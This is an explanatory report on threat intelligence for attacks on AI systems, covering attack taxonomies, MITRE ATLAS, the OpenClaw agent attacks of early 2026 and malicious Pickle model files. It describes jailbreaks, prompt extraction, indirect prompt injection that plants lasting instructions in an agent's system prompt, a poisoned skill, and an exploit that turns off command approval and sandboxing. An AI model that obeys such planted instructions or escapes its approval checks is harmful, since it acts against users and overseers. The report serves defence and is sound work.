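# Threat intelligence on attacks against AI systems, and why security teams fall behind

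## Threat intelligence and attacks on AI systems

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave, which analysts collect and organise so that defenders can act on it. Companies and governments have long used it against ordinary cyberattacks, mainly to learn which files, network addresses and techniques to watch for. AI systems give attackers new targets. An attacker can tamper with a model's training data, give a trained model an input that it misinterprets, copy a model by querying it, or hide instructions in a document that an AI assistant will later open. Intelligence about these attacks exists, but it is newer and much less extensive than intelligence about ordinary cyberattacks.

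Threat intelligence work is a cycle of collection, analysis, distribution, use and feedback. Suppose a researcher downloads an AI model from a public website and notices that the file contacts an unknown server as soon as a program opens it. Collection means gathering raw traces such as the file, the server's address and the account that uploaded the file. In analysis, somebody works out what the file does, whether the contact is hostile or just clumsy programming, and how confident to be about it. Distribution means sending the finding to others in a form they can read, sometimes through an ISAC (an information sharing and analysis centre, through which organisations exchange threat intelligence). In the use stage, a bank's security team loads the finding into its scanners and blocks the file. In feedback, the bank reports that the finding caught something or raised a false alarm over a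 harmless file, and the analysts correct the finding if necessary.

An indicator is an observable sign of an attack, such as the server's address in this example. A technique is the general method of attack, which here is hiding a program inside a model file and waiting for someone to open it. A feed is a regularly updated stream or catalogue of indicators and techniques that people or machines read.

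### The pyramid of pain

Some indicators are worth far more than others, as the security analyst David Bianco argued in a blog post, *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013). He wrote it after the security firm Mandiant published a report on a hacking group known as APT1. The report's appendices listed many of the group's domain names and described in detail how more than 40 of its tools behaved. Bianco saw a lot of discussion of the domain names but very little of the tools, and concluded that almost nobody was using the report effectively.

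His pyramid ranks indicators by how much trouble blocking them causes an attacker. File hashes are at the bottom. A hash is a short, fixed-length string computed from a file's entire contents. Two different files almost never share one, so a match is about as certain as evidence gets in this field. But if the attacker flips one bit in an unused part of the file, or adds an empty byte at the end, the hash changes completely and the malicious program still runs as before.

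Network addresses come next, and a competent attacker can change them at will. Switching to a new domain name takes slightly more effort, since the attacker has to register it and it may take a day or two to become visible across the internet. The middle of the pyramid contains small peculiarities of an attacker's software, such as a stray semicolon in the name a scanning tool gives to websites. If a defender blocks on the semicolon, the attacker has to work out what gave the tool away and fix it. Making the whole tool unusable sets the attacker back further, because they must find or write another and learn to use it.

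Bianco puts attackers' methods at the top. One of his examples is stealing stored login credentials from a computer and reusing them to get into others. Many programs can do this, but a defender who recognises the method, perhaps in the login records, catches it whichever program the attacker uses. The attacker must then learn a new method or give up.

The same ranking is awkward for defenders, because the intelligence that is easiest to share is also the quickest to go stale. *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1*, from Sqrrl, a security company that employed Bianco, points out that hashes and addresses are easy to acquire and load into security tools, whereas methods are hard to identify and apply. Bianco argued from experience and did not measure how long attackers take to recover at each level. His idea has still lasted, and *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke,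 2024) describes a detection methodology based on it that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense released in 2023.

### The main families of attack

NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a common vocabulary for attacks on AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025, NIST AI 100-2 E2025) separates predictive AI, which classifies or scores things, from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Within each category, it sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, can control and knows, and by whether the attack happens during training or after release.

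Evasion means altering an input so that a deployed model misclassifies it. Researchers have made an image classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them, though a human driver would still recognise the signs. Criminals also use evasion, usually with cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks by people trying to claim unemployment money fraudulently. Many used masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. In another case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers looked at 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using the elaborate mathematical methods common in the research literature.

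In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself so that the model later misbehaves. Spam filters are a common target because they keep learning from the mail they receive. Attackers once sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to train its filter to let their later malicious messages through. A backdoor is a more serious variant, in which the model behaves normally until the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture, and then gives the answer the attacker chose.

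In a privacy attack, the attacker wants information inside the system. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a rare disease, an outsider who can establish that a certain person's record was in the training data learns that person's diagnosis. NIST also classes model extraction as a privacy attack, though there the attacker wants the model itself. For example, if a firm sells house valuations through a website, a rival could submit thousands of invented houses and train its own model on the replies. According to theoretical work cited by Vassilev and colleagues, the rival can't extract an exact copy, but it only needs a model that performs about as well. Attackers can also use a copy to prepare an attack on the original. To get past Proofpoint's email protection, researchers trained a substitute model, studied it, and used what they learned on the real system.

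Misuse applies to generative AI. The attacker wants the model to produce something its owner has tried to block, and usually uses a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make the model break its rules. In a familiar kind, the attacker asks a chatbot to play a character who has no rules, then asks the character the forbidden question.

Prompt injection places instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its operator. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer might get a shop's chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions by telling it to repeat every sentence of the conversation so far. Researchers used a small set of fixed requests like this to extract more than 60% of the hidden prompts for some combinations of models and datasets.

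In the indirect form, a third party plants the instructions, and the user is often the victim. For example, someone might email you an instruction to forward your messages to another address, and your AI assistant might obey it while summarising your inbox. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. They say that existing defences do not fully protect against it, and that designers may have to assume such attacks will happen wherever a model reads untrusted material.

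*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, objects that NIST's classes overlap. Model poisoning has three separate identifiers, and two other entries describe the same attack in terms of different goals. The guide instead sorts attacks by technical method into eleven types. Overlapping classes are a problem for threat intelligence because two analysts can give one attack different labels, and a search for either label will then miss records filed under the other. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has also carried a notice of an error on the page where the index of identifiers begins, so anyone who copies the identifiers into a database should check for a corrected edition.

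Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that NIST's work, MITRE ATLAS (a public catalogue of techniques used against AI systems) and the lists of the security group OWASP each cover only part of the field and are weak on systems of several cooperating agents. An agent here is an AI system that uses tools and takes actions over several steps with little human input. The criticism about agents is fair, since Vassilev and colleagues themselves say research on agent security is at an early stage. The comparison as a whole deserves some suspicion, because Cisco sells security products and its own framework is the only one in the report's comparison table with a "yes" in every row.

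Bianco's pyramid fits prompts well at the bottom but less well at the top. A list of known malicious prompts fails in the same way as a list of hashes, because an attacker can write "pilfer" for "steal", encode the request, or translate it into a language that the safety training barely covered. At the top, Bianco's argument depends on attackers being people, who need time to learn new behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues describe set-ups in which one model writes jailbreaks, another receives them and a third judges the results, with nobody refining the attempts by hand. An attacker using such a system could plausibly switch methods with little effort. Detecting a jailbreak technique is still better than detecting one prompt, but it may not cause attackers nearly as much difficulty as Bianco had in mind.

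### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

In all of the cases above, the AI system is the target. The phrase "AI threat" also covers criminals' use of AI as a tool against other targets. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Polish research arm of the telecoms company Orange, lists the common uses: automated malware production, phishing messages that imitate official ones, deepfaked voices and video, and denial-of-service attacks with better-organised traffic. A phishing email written by a chatbot still comes from an address, links to a domain and targets a person, like any other phishing email. An email with hidden instructions for an AI assistant may look similar in the inbox, but a defender has to search it for quite different things. A few attacks belong to both groups, such as the deepfakes that people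 presented to ID.me's face checks.

Many products sold as "AI threat intelligence" cover only attacks that use AI, not attacks on AI systems. This is probably because a vendor that already sells lists of phishing domains and malware hashes can cover AI-written phishing and malware without collecting new kinds of data. Attacks on AI systems leave traces in prompt logs, training data and model files, which are held by the customer or the model's developer. Most vendors of ordinary feeds have never had access to them. The label can also mean ordinary threat intelligence compiled with the help of an AI system. A buyer can check whether a product covers attacks on AI by asking for a few sample records and seeing whether any of them concerns a model, a dataset or a prompt. The two kinds of attack are also confused in research. Krawczyk and colleagues set out to study attacks on AI, but their chapter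 on threats opens with phishing and deepfakes.

### How much intelligence there is

Krawczyk and colleagues reviewed the literature to find out what a threat intelligence collection for AI systems could draw on. They searched Google Scholar, Scopus and similar databases for six phrases, including "CTI for AI" (CTI is cyber threat intelligence), "AI incidents" and "AI vulnerabilities". They also followed up the references in the papers they found, and read the papers for frameworks, data sources and indicators. They don't say how many papers they found or rejected. Their search terms omit "poisoning", "prompt injection" and "adversarial machine learning", which would find most of the technical work. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 references on adversarial machine learning in a single preprint archive between 2021 and July 2024. The review is therefore a decent guide to the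 places that publish records about AI attacks, but not to the research on the attacks themselves.

The review divides its sources into three groups. Vulnerability sources describe weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, as the CVE system of public identifiers does for flaws in ordinary software. Incident sources describe past events and who was harmed by them. Adversary sources, chiefly ATLAS, describe how attackers operate. The review also covers collections of malicious prompts and a handful of published investigations into malicious model files.

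They conclude that the sources offer a foundation but "remain incomplete". They rate ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, as the most mature and reliable. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is promising but needs more contributors. Many of the specialised datasets have quality problems, and reports on malicious models are reliable in some cases but cover very little.

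By March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,366 distinct incidents, while only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports were visible in AVID. The larger number includes incidents with no attacker, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian or a trading algorithm setting off a market crash. The sample AVID entry that Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce describes a language model that rates the same neutral sentence differently depending on the country it mentions. That is a real fault, but it gives a security team no attacker to block. They also cite one study that documented 89 real-world attack scenarios against machine-learning systems, and another that found 11,497 cybersecurity incidents of all kinds in the eighteen months to March 2025. The two studies counted by different rules, so the ratio means little, but analysts of attacks on AI still have far fewer cases to work from.

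### One record, field by field

Where records of attacks on AI systems exist, they can be shared in the same format as ordinary threat intelligence. The standard format is STIX, maintained by the standards body OASIS, which released a review draft of the current version, *STIX™ Version 2.1*, in 2019. TAXII is the companion protocol for sending the records. A producer keeps them in collections on a server, and a subscriber's software periodically requests new ones.

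The table shows a simplified STIX record for a malicious model file. The file, its hash and its repository are real, but the producer, dates and confidence score are invented for illustration. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce the real details from an investigation by the security firm ReversingLabs into models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. The file is in Pickle, a Python format that can carry commands that run when a program opens the file.

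| Field | Value | What a defender can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| type | indicator | Load the record as something to search for, separately from background reports |
| created_by_ref | Example Research Lab | Judge the record by the producer's past accuracy, and know where to send a correction |
| name | Malicious Pickle file, repository glockr1/ballr7 | Understand an alert at a glance, and search download logs for the repository |
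| indicator_types | malicious-activity | Put it ahead of records that are merely odd |
| pattern | SHA-1 hash equals `79601f536b1b351c695507bf37236139f42201b0` | Compare every stored or incoming model file automatically |
| valid_from | 1 March 2026 | Know from when the producer vouches for the record |
| valid_until | 1 March 2028 | Drop the record on that date |
| confidence | 90 | Block at once, where a score of 40 might only justify an alert |
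| kill_chain_phases | execution | Assume, if someone opened the file, that the attacker's code has run |
| linked attack pattern | ATLAS AML.T0011.000, unsafe machine-learning artifacts | Look up the method and search for other files that use it |

Most of this happens without a person reading anything. According to EclecticIQ's product documentation page *STIX 2.1 indicator*, its platform determines an incoming record's type from the record's pattern, so that a hash can go onto a watchlist of file hashes.

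An indicator's end date needs care. Sumo Logic's *Upload formats*, another vendor's documentation, describes a format in which an indicator with no end date never expires. That does little harm for a file hash, since a malicious file stays malicious, but network addresses change hands. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce a list of four addresses that the security firm NSFOCUS connected with malicious models on Hugging Face. One had last taken part in a known attack in 2019. Two had no recorded attacks and belonged to research networks in Sri Lanka and South Korea, so a team that blocked all four permanently might cut itself off from legitimate researchers and gain nothing.

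The last row of the table shows a practical consequence of the disputes over classification. Kiribuchi and colleagues match malicious code inside a model file to an ATLAS entry but find no counterpart in NIST's index, although Vassilev and colleagues do mention malicious code in their discussion of suppliers. They leave ordinary cyberattacks on the platforms that run AI to other taxonomies, and a model file containing malicious code is close to being one of those attacks. A team that sorted its records by NIST identifiers alone could easily have no category for such a file.

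The record also sits at the bottom of Bianco's pyramid. The same repository held a second malicious file, in PyTorch format, with a different hash, and another repository held two more. The four files need four hash records, but ReversingLabs tied the case to a single network address. A rule that raises an alarm whenever a model file tries to run commands on opening could catch all four files and the attacker's next version. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest fuzzy hashing as a middle course. It gives similar files similar values, so a slightly altered copy still matches, which is why Bianco ranked fuzzy hashes higher, alongside tools. Krawczyk and colleagues draw their evidence largely from ordinary malware and general data retrieval, and they leave practical testing of indicators made for AI to future work.

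STIX can describe a malicious model because the model is a file, and STIX has been able to describe files for years. But it has no standard object for a prompt or a poisoned training example. A producer who wants to share a jailbreak has to write a custom extension, which the recipient's software may ignore, or paste the text into the description field, where an analyst can read it but scanners will not process it.

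## MITRE ATLAS and the OpenClaw attacks of early 2026

A record of a malicious model file has a field that points to MITRE ATLAS, where a defender can read about the attack method the file uses. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs government-funded research centres, developed ATLAS with Microsoft. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, the project began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and got its present name in 2021.

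Adding an attack to MITRE's catalogue takes time because somebody has to find it, write it up and persuade MITRE to publish it. OpenClaw, an AI agent that gained a huge following within two weeks in January 2026, is a good test of whether this process is fast enough to help.

### How ATLAS is organised

ATLAS has the same structure as ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattack techniques. Its top level consists of tactics, which are the attacker's aims at different stages, such as getting into a system or sending stolen data out of it. Each tactic has techniques for achieving it, and some techniques have sub-techniques for their variants. ATLAS also contains mitigations, which are defences that MITRE links to the techniques they may stop, and case studies, which break an attack into steps and identify the technique used in each.

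Some AI assistants keep notes between conversations, such as a user's preference for morning flights. If an assistant reads a web page with hidden instructions and saves them in its notes, the instructions can affect what it does in later conversations. ATLAS calls this technique AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) and lists it under the Persistence tactic, because the attacker wants a lasting hold on the system. The Memory sub-technique covers instructions saved between conversations, and the Thread sub-technique covers instructions that last for one conversation. In its report on OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) suggests several mitigations for this technique, including hardening the memory, logging what the agent does, and separating the part that reads untrusted material from the part that takes actions.

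Entries like this one explain how an attack reaches the model and what the attacker gains, but they are less useful for recognising the text of an attack. *SoK* (2026), a paper that classifies prompt injections by their content, leaves ATLAS's prompt injection entries out of its scheme because they describe delivery channels. A team can learn from ATLAS that hostile instructions may arrive through a web page, but it mostly needs other sources to learn what those instructions usually look like.

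ShadowRay, a typical case study of real abuse, concerns Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many computers. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) explains that one part of Ray accepted jobs without checking who had sent them. Security scanners did not report the problem because people still disagreed about whether it was a flaw or a feature. For seven months, unknown attackers ran their own jobs on other people's machines, stole sensitive information and mined cryptocurrency. The paper quotes an estimate of almost $1 billion for the hijacked machines and computing time. Defenders can learn from the case that a clean scan may only mean the scanner's makers considered the problem a feature, a lesson that no single technique entry would contain.

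### Who contributes, and what MITRE accepts

Much of the recent material comes from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has run with outside partners since 2024. Colter and colleagues name 15 partners in the first phase. Some, such as CrowdStrike and HiddenLayer, sell security products, while others, including JPMorgan Chase and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare, are mainly potential victims.

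Among the partners, the bank Standard Chartered helped identify the danger that attackers who hold a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can undo its safety training. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton gathered evidence for a technique already in the catalogue, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. In one example, researchers recovered more than 10,000 pieces of training data from ChatGPT for $200 in query costs, then used the technique to separate memorised text from invented text. Intel argued for logging as a mitigation, because a team with no record of who queried its model has little to investigate after an attack.

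*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) names 16 contributors to the phase that ended with the April 2026 updates, including five banks. Microsoft is on both lists, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are on neither. Their absence leaves a gap because the companies that run the most popular models hold the logs in which many attacks would be visible. Some of these companies publish their findings in their own reports.

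Organisations outside the project can also propose techniques, mitigations and case studies, and MITRE decides what to publish. According to MITRE (2023), the catalogue is based on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by security groups and red teams (people who test a system by attacking it with permission). The fact sheet's example of a real attack is a fraud against a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, with losses of over $77 million.

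MITRE accepted a case study from Trend Micro, a security company, on the poisoning of an AI model stored in a container registry, an online store of packaged software. The company's researchers had found more than 8,000 registries open to the internet. About 70% let outsiders change the contents, and 1,453 AI models were at risk. When it announced the acceptance, Trend Micro noted that MITRE had accepted only 31 studies since 2020.

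MITRE's ATLAS catalogue probably contains more of the attacks that researchers look for than of those that victims suffer. Security companies gain publicity when MITRE accepts their discoveries, while a bank that admits its model was poisoned mostly faces awkward questions from customers. MITRE also runs a database where organisations can share incidents anonymously, which may reduce the imbalance.

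### The maturity labels

In September 2025 MITRE began labeling each technique by the strength of the evidence for it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "Feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic AI system, and "Realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Poisoning an AI assistant's memory would count as feasible if university researchers did it to a small assistant they had built. It would count as demonstrated if a security company did it to a product people use, and as realized if a thief did it to someone's assistant and the victim reported it.

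A team with limited time can use the labels to decide what to deal with first, and Secure AI has added a filter to the ATLAS website for this purpose. But the labels don't measure how common an attack is. One incident is enough for "realized", so a technique that criminals used once in 2022 has the same label as one they use every day. An attack that victims hide or never notice can stay at "demonstrated" for years. Maturity is therefore a weak stand-in for real-world likelihood, which is how MITRE uses it in the OpenClaw report.

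### The growth of the catalogue

MITRE counted 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies in ATLAS when it launched the website in June 2021 (MITRE, 2021). By September 2025 it counted 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an outside summary of MITRE's data file for May 2026, gives 101 techniques. MITRE added 35 techniques in those eight months, nearly as many as in the previous four years. It has since released a July version, but the header of its data file still gives 27 May as the date of the last change to the matrix (MITRE, 2026). The May count is probably still right, unless MITRE changed the matrix without updating the header.

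Other published counts for 2026 are confusing. EC-Council, a training and certification company, gives 170 techniques, probably because it includes sub-techniques. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques for November 2025, citing MITRE's change log. Another web page, titled *MITRE ATLAS*, gives the same totals for version 5.4.0, although Vectra AI describes that version as a February 2026 update with additions. Anyone who quotes a total should take it from MITRE's file and say whether it includes sub-techniques.

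MITRE also updates ATLAS more often than it used to. Its list of updates has 18 entries between June 2021 and October 2025, about one every three months, with a gap of seven months in 2024. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS has since moved to monthly releases, and the version numbers are now dates. ATT&CK gets a new major version twice a year, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense. Monthly releases help a team that checks the catalogue regularly, but a course revised once a year will quickly fall out of date.

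The ATLAS catalogue can grow without any increase in attacks. The September 2025 release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, nearly all about AI agents, but only one case study. MITRE developed the agent entries with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Zenity already had its own catalogue of ways to attack them, so many entries could be added at once. Four of the 15 entries cover an attacker finding out how an agent is set up, with one for the general technique and three for different parts of the set-up. MITRE could have described the same behaviour in a single entry.

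Some entries describe methods much older than ATLAS. In June 2021, 14 of the 16 tactics came directly from ATT&CK, as did several techniques. Other entries describe methods that have been used only in research. PromptRiskDB's *AI Security Reference*, part of a site that republishes MITRE's data, lists three newly indexed techniques, all labeled "feasible".

The catalogue's growth also depends on how much effort goes into it. Cunningham and Dotter credit Secure AI with helping to develop or update the matrix through more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. Sixteen organisations working to a monthly schedule will write more entries than a small team without one, even if attackers change nothing. A real increase in attacks may also add nothing to the catalogue. The 80,000 attempts to fool ID.me's face checks would fit under a handful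 of techniques, and another 80,000 like them would require no new ones.

The number of case studies is closer to a count of events, but it includes demonstrations. EC-Council counts 57 "real-world" case studies and Vectra AI counts 42. Calling them all "real-world" is misleading because MITRE marks some as exercises, including some about OpenClaw.

### OpenClaw's first weeks

OpenClaw is a personal AI assistant that people install on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It can run commands, control a web browser, send messages and carry out a series of tasks without asking at each step. Users can extend it with "skills", small add-ons they download from a public registry called ClawdHub. To be useful, it needs access to the user's accounts, so an attacker who takes over the assistant gets that access too.

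The program apparently dates from November 2025, but most people first heard of it in late January 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a security firm, cites a CNBC report that the program gained over 145,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in under two weeks. A star is closer to a bookmark than an installation. The firm also says over 100,000 people had given the agent access to their systems.

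OpenClaw was called Clawdbot until 27 January and then Moltbot until 29 or 30 January. An analyst who searched for "OpenClaw" in February could easily miss the first warnings, which used the name "Clawdbot". MITRE's report uses "OpenClaw" throughout, even for events before the final name change.

### The four investigations

MITRE investigated four cases, which it dated between 25 January and 3 February. In the first and simplest, dated 25 January, security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to anyone on the internet. According to MITRE's record, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, the panels displayed unencrypted keys for other services, including Anthropic, Telegram, Slack and Signal. He could also chat with the agent, and through it he obtained full administrator rights inside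 the container, the closed-off environment where the agent ran.

With the keys, O'Reilly could have copied entire private conversations and sent messages in the owner's name, but MITRE does not claim that he did either. Other companies' accounts differ slightly on the scale and date. Xcitium's *ClawdBot Security Flaw Exposes 900+ AI Gateways Worldwide* dates the discovery to 23 January and counts more than 900 exposed systems. Resecurity's *Clawdbot / Moltbot* reports that the company itself identified hundreds, many with weak login checks or unsafe default settings.

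In the second case, dated 26 January, researchers put a poisoned skill on ClawdHub. It contained a hidden prompt that got the agent to run code the researchers had chosen on the user's computer. Code like that could have stolen passwords or files. The agent already had permission to run code, so the skill didn't need to exploit a flaw in the computer.

MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads of this skill within an hour, but the number of people who installed it could be much lower. MITRE gives the figure while explaining how weaknesses in an API, an interface through which programs communicate, could make a skill look trustworthy, so the researchers may have inflated the download counter. Either way, a high download count was poor evidence that a skill was safe.

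The third case, dated 1 February, involved an ordinary software flaw with the public identifier CVE-2026-25253. If a user clicked a link to a malicious web page, the attacker could take control of the whole computer within milliseconds. In the process, the attack switched off the requirement that the user approve dangerous commands and the closed-off environment that contained the agent's commands. PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw 1-Click Remote Code Execution* links the record to DepthFirst and marks it as an exercise. Tech Jacks Solutions rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 on CVSS, the usual ten-point scale.

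The fourth case, dated 3 February, came from HiddenLayer, a security company that had been a partner in Secure AI. Its researchers built a web page containing hidden instructions, a technique called indirect prompt injection. When OpenClaw read the page, the agent ran a script that added the researchers' instructions to its future system prompts, which it reads before starting work. After that single visit, the researchers could keep sending the agent new commands from a remote server, which would give a real attacker lasting control of it.

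### Demonstrations and real abuse

Researchers carried out all four attacks, and MITRE names no criminal in any of them. But the label "exercise" covers quite different situations. In the first case, O'Reilly looked at panels that real people had left open with real keys in them, so those people were already in danger, whether or not a criminal had found them yet. In the fourth, HiddenLayer demonstrated what a hostile page could do, which shows only that people could be in danger.

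Some security companies reported real attacks at the same time. Xcitium states that attackers were exploiting the exposed systems. This is quite believable, since a criminal could have found them with the same public search engine O'Reilly used. But Xcitium sells protection against such attacks, and the discovery it describes is the one MITRE recorded as an exercise.

Malicious extensions are probably another form of real abuse. Tenable's *From Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw* lists them among the "severe and active threats" to users, along with exposed control panels and ways around the login. Researchers made the poisoned skill of 26 January as a demonstration, so counting it among criminal skills would overstate the danger.

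The maturity labels don't show which attacks on OpenClaw were real, because each label covers a technique's use against any target. MITRE's table applies "realized" to the compromise of AI software through its suppliers, which includes skills, and to the theft of data through an agent's tools. PromptRiskDB's page on attacks against internet-facing applications could easily mislead a reader, because it carries the label "realized" and lists the exposed OpenClaw panels as a case study. Criminals have attacked such applications, but the OpenClaw case was an exercise.

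### What MITRE concluded

MITRE published its report on 9 February, six days after the date of the last case. Cunningham and Dotter mention that Secure AI helped produce the first "ATLAS Rapid Response Report", which is almost certainly this one. The report's main argument is that the worst attacks on agents may come from abusing features and trust, not only from programming errors. A skill that contains an instruction to run a command uses the agent as its designers intended, so a scanner that looks for faulty code could pass the skill.

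MITRE reports seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw". They are best understood as additions to the catalogue prompted by OpenClaw rather than previously unknown attacks. The same paragraph describes all the techniques as fairly mature, because people had already demonstrated or used them elsewhere. Some names in the accompanying table, such as Drive-by Compromise and Escape to Host, also appear in ATT&CK, where they describe ordinary attacks. Others had been in ATLAS since September 2025. The table does not mark which seven are new.

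The techniques that recur across cases are more useful for a defender to know. MITRE often found direct and indirect prompt injection, the use of the agent's own tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these "chokepoint" techniques that adversaries rely on. If many attacks depend on the same step, a defence at that step can stop all of them. For example, stealing emails and stealing passwords both require the agent to use a tool, so requiring a person's approval before the agent sends anything out could block both.

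Four cases are a small sample for a claim about what adversaries rely on, especially when researchers produced all four. Researchers choose attacks that are novel or make a striking demonstration. A criminal might just collect keys from open panels and never use prompt injection. The finding about tools is still convincing, because an agent can do little harm without them, whoever the attacker is.

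The table lists mitigations as "Still Under Investigation" for User Execution: Malicious Link, Escape to Host and Modify AI Agent Configuration. These three entries are the main steps of the one-click attack, the most severe of the four, in which the victim clicks a link, the attacker changes the settings and the agent's commands run outside their closed-off environment. MITRE therefore had no defence to recommend against these steps. PromptRiskDB also lists no defences for the case.

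This gap weakens some of MITRE's other advice. For several techniques, MITRE recommends that a person approve the agent's actions, but in the one-click attack the attacker first turned off the approval request. Approval is a reliable defence only if neither the agent nor anyone who has taken it over can change the setting that controls approval.

### What a defender could have known

The most useful information for a careful defender was available four months before the crisis, in MITRE's September 2025 ATLAS release. It had entries for poisoned memory, changes to an agent's configuration, credentials stored in that configuration and data theft through an agent's tools, all of which reappear in the OpenClaw report. Krawczyk and colleagues value ATLAS partly because it helps analysts anticipate threats, and in this case it could have. A security team could have turned the entries into questions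 about any new agent, such as where it keeps its keys and whether something it reads can change its settings, and OpenClaw would have done badly on both.

To find out that colleagues were installing Clawdbot, a security team needed ordinary news and a good idea of what was running on its own machines, because the ATLAS catalogue could not provide that information. Tech Jacks Solutions calls Clawdbot a major "shadow AI" risk, meaning AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval.

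| Date | New information | What a defender could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | ATLAS entries on poisoned memory, altered settings and stored credentials | Check new agents for these weaknesses before allowing them |
| 23–27 January 2026 | Control panels open to the whole internet | Find the organisation's own panels, close them and replace every key they contained |
| 26 January | A poisoned skill in the public registry | Block skills that nobody has reviewed, however popular they look |
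| 1–6 February | CVE-2026-25253 and its severity score | Find affected versions and stop using them until they are fixed |
| 3 February | A web page that leaves lasting instructions in the agent | Inspect saved instructions, and keep agents with powerful tools away from untrusted pages |
| 9 February | MITRE's comparison of the four cases | Plan controls and practice attacks around the recurring techniques |

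The dates in the table come from MITRE's report and the companies' accounts, and a busy team might have heard the news later. The exposed panels are the easiest case to judge. Constantinescu (2026), in *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks*, described them on 27 January for the security company Bitdefender. A team that read his article could close its panels that afternoon. If it waited for MITRE's report, its keys would have been exposed for another 13 days. Closing the panels would not have been enough by then, because anyone who had already copied the keys could keep using them.

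For the one-click flaw, the CVE identifier was more useful than the ATLAS entry. A team could use it to identify the affected product and search for that product by name in its software inventory. The ATLAS entry described how the attack worked, but the mitigations were still under investigation, so the team could do little about it.

MITRE's report was most useful for slower work, such as choosing which agents to allow in a company or designing tests for them, where one comparison of four attacks helps more than a dozen blog posts raising the alarm. Secure AI has also begun writing scripts that let defenders practise against imitation attacks, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. MITRE counted techniques rather than victims, so the report does not show how many OpenClaw users criminals robbed.

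## Malicious model files on public repositories

Public repositories of AI models have the same weakness as the registry of OpenClaw add-ons, because strangers upload files that other people open on their own computers. Hugging Face, the largest of these repositories, hosts millions of models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two ways a downloaded model can do harm. The file may carry a program that attacks the computer as soon as someone opens it, or the file may be clean but contain a model with a backdoor from its training. Analysts can describe the harmful programs with hashes and addresses, like any other malware, but they have much less to share about backdoors.

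### Why opening a model can run a program

Many developers save their models in Pickle. A Pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out one by one to rebuild the model. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *DITTO* that most of these instructions do routine work such as putting numbers into lists, but a few can fetch a function from elsewhere on the computer and run it. Legitimate models sometimes need this to rebuild their more complicated parts. An attacker needs only two instructions, GLOBAL to fetch the function that passes commands to the operating system and REDUCE to run that function with a command of their own. The command runs while the file is loading, so the victim doesn't have to use the model.

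Safetensors and GGUF are newer formats that allow only a few fixed kinds of data. A safetensors file contains numbers and labels but no instructions to run when it is opened, which prevents this kind of attack. The format doesn't restrict how those numbers make the model behave, so converting a poisoned model from Pickle to safetensors would remove any hidden program but leave the backdoor.

Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues found Pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The repositories were created between July 2025 and June 2026, and each had more than 1,000 downloads a month. The most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month. A company that banned Pickle outright would lose some mainstream models unless it converted them first. A milder precaution is a restricted loader, which runs only approved functions.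 But one such loader, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation, which gives users a good reason to turn the protection off.

### How ReversingLabs found two malicious models

The malicious file in the sample STIX record came from an investigation by ReversingLabs, which sells a product that checks model files for suspicious abilities. The product has separate rules for Pickle data that can run code, start new processes or open network connections, and two models on Hugging Face triggered all three. Analysts took the files apart and found that each began with a reverse shell, a small program that connects to the attacker's computer and lets the attacker send commands to the victim's machine. The attacker had written the network address into the program, where the analysts could read it.

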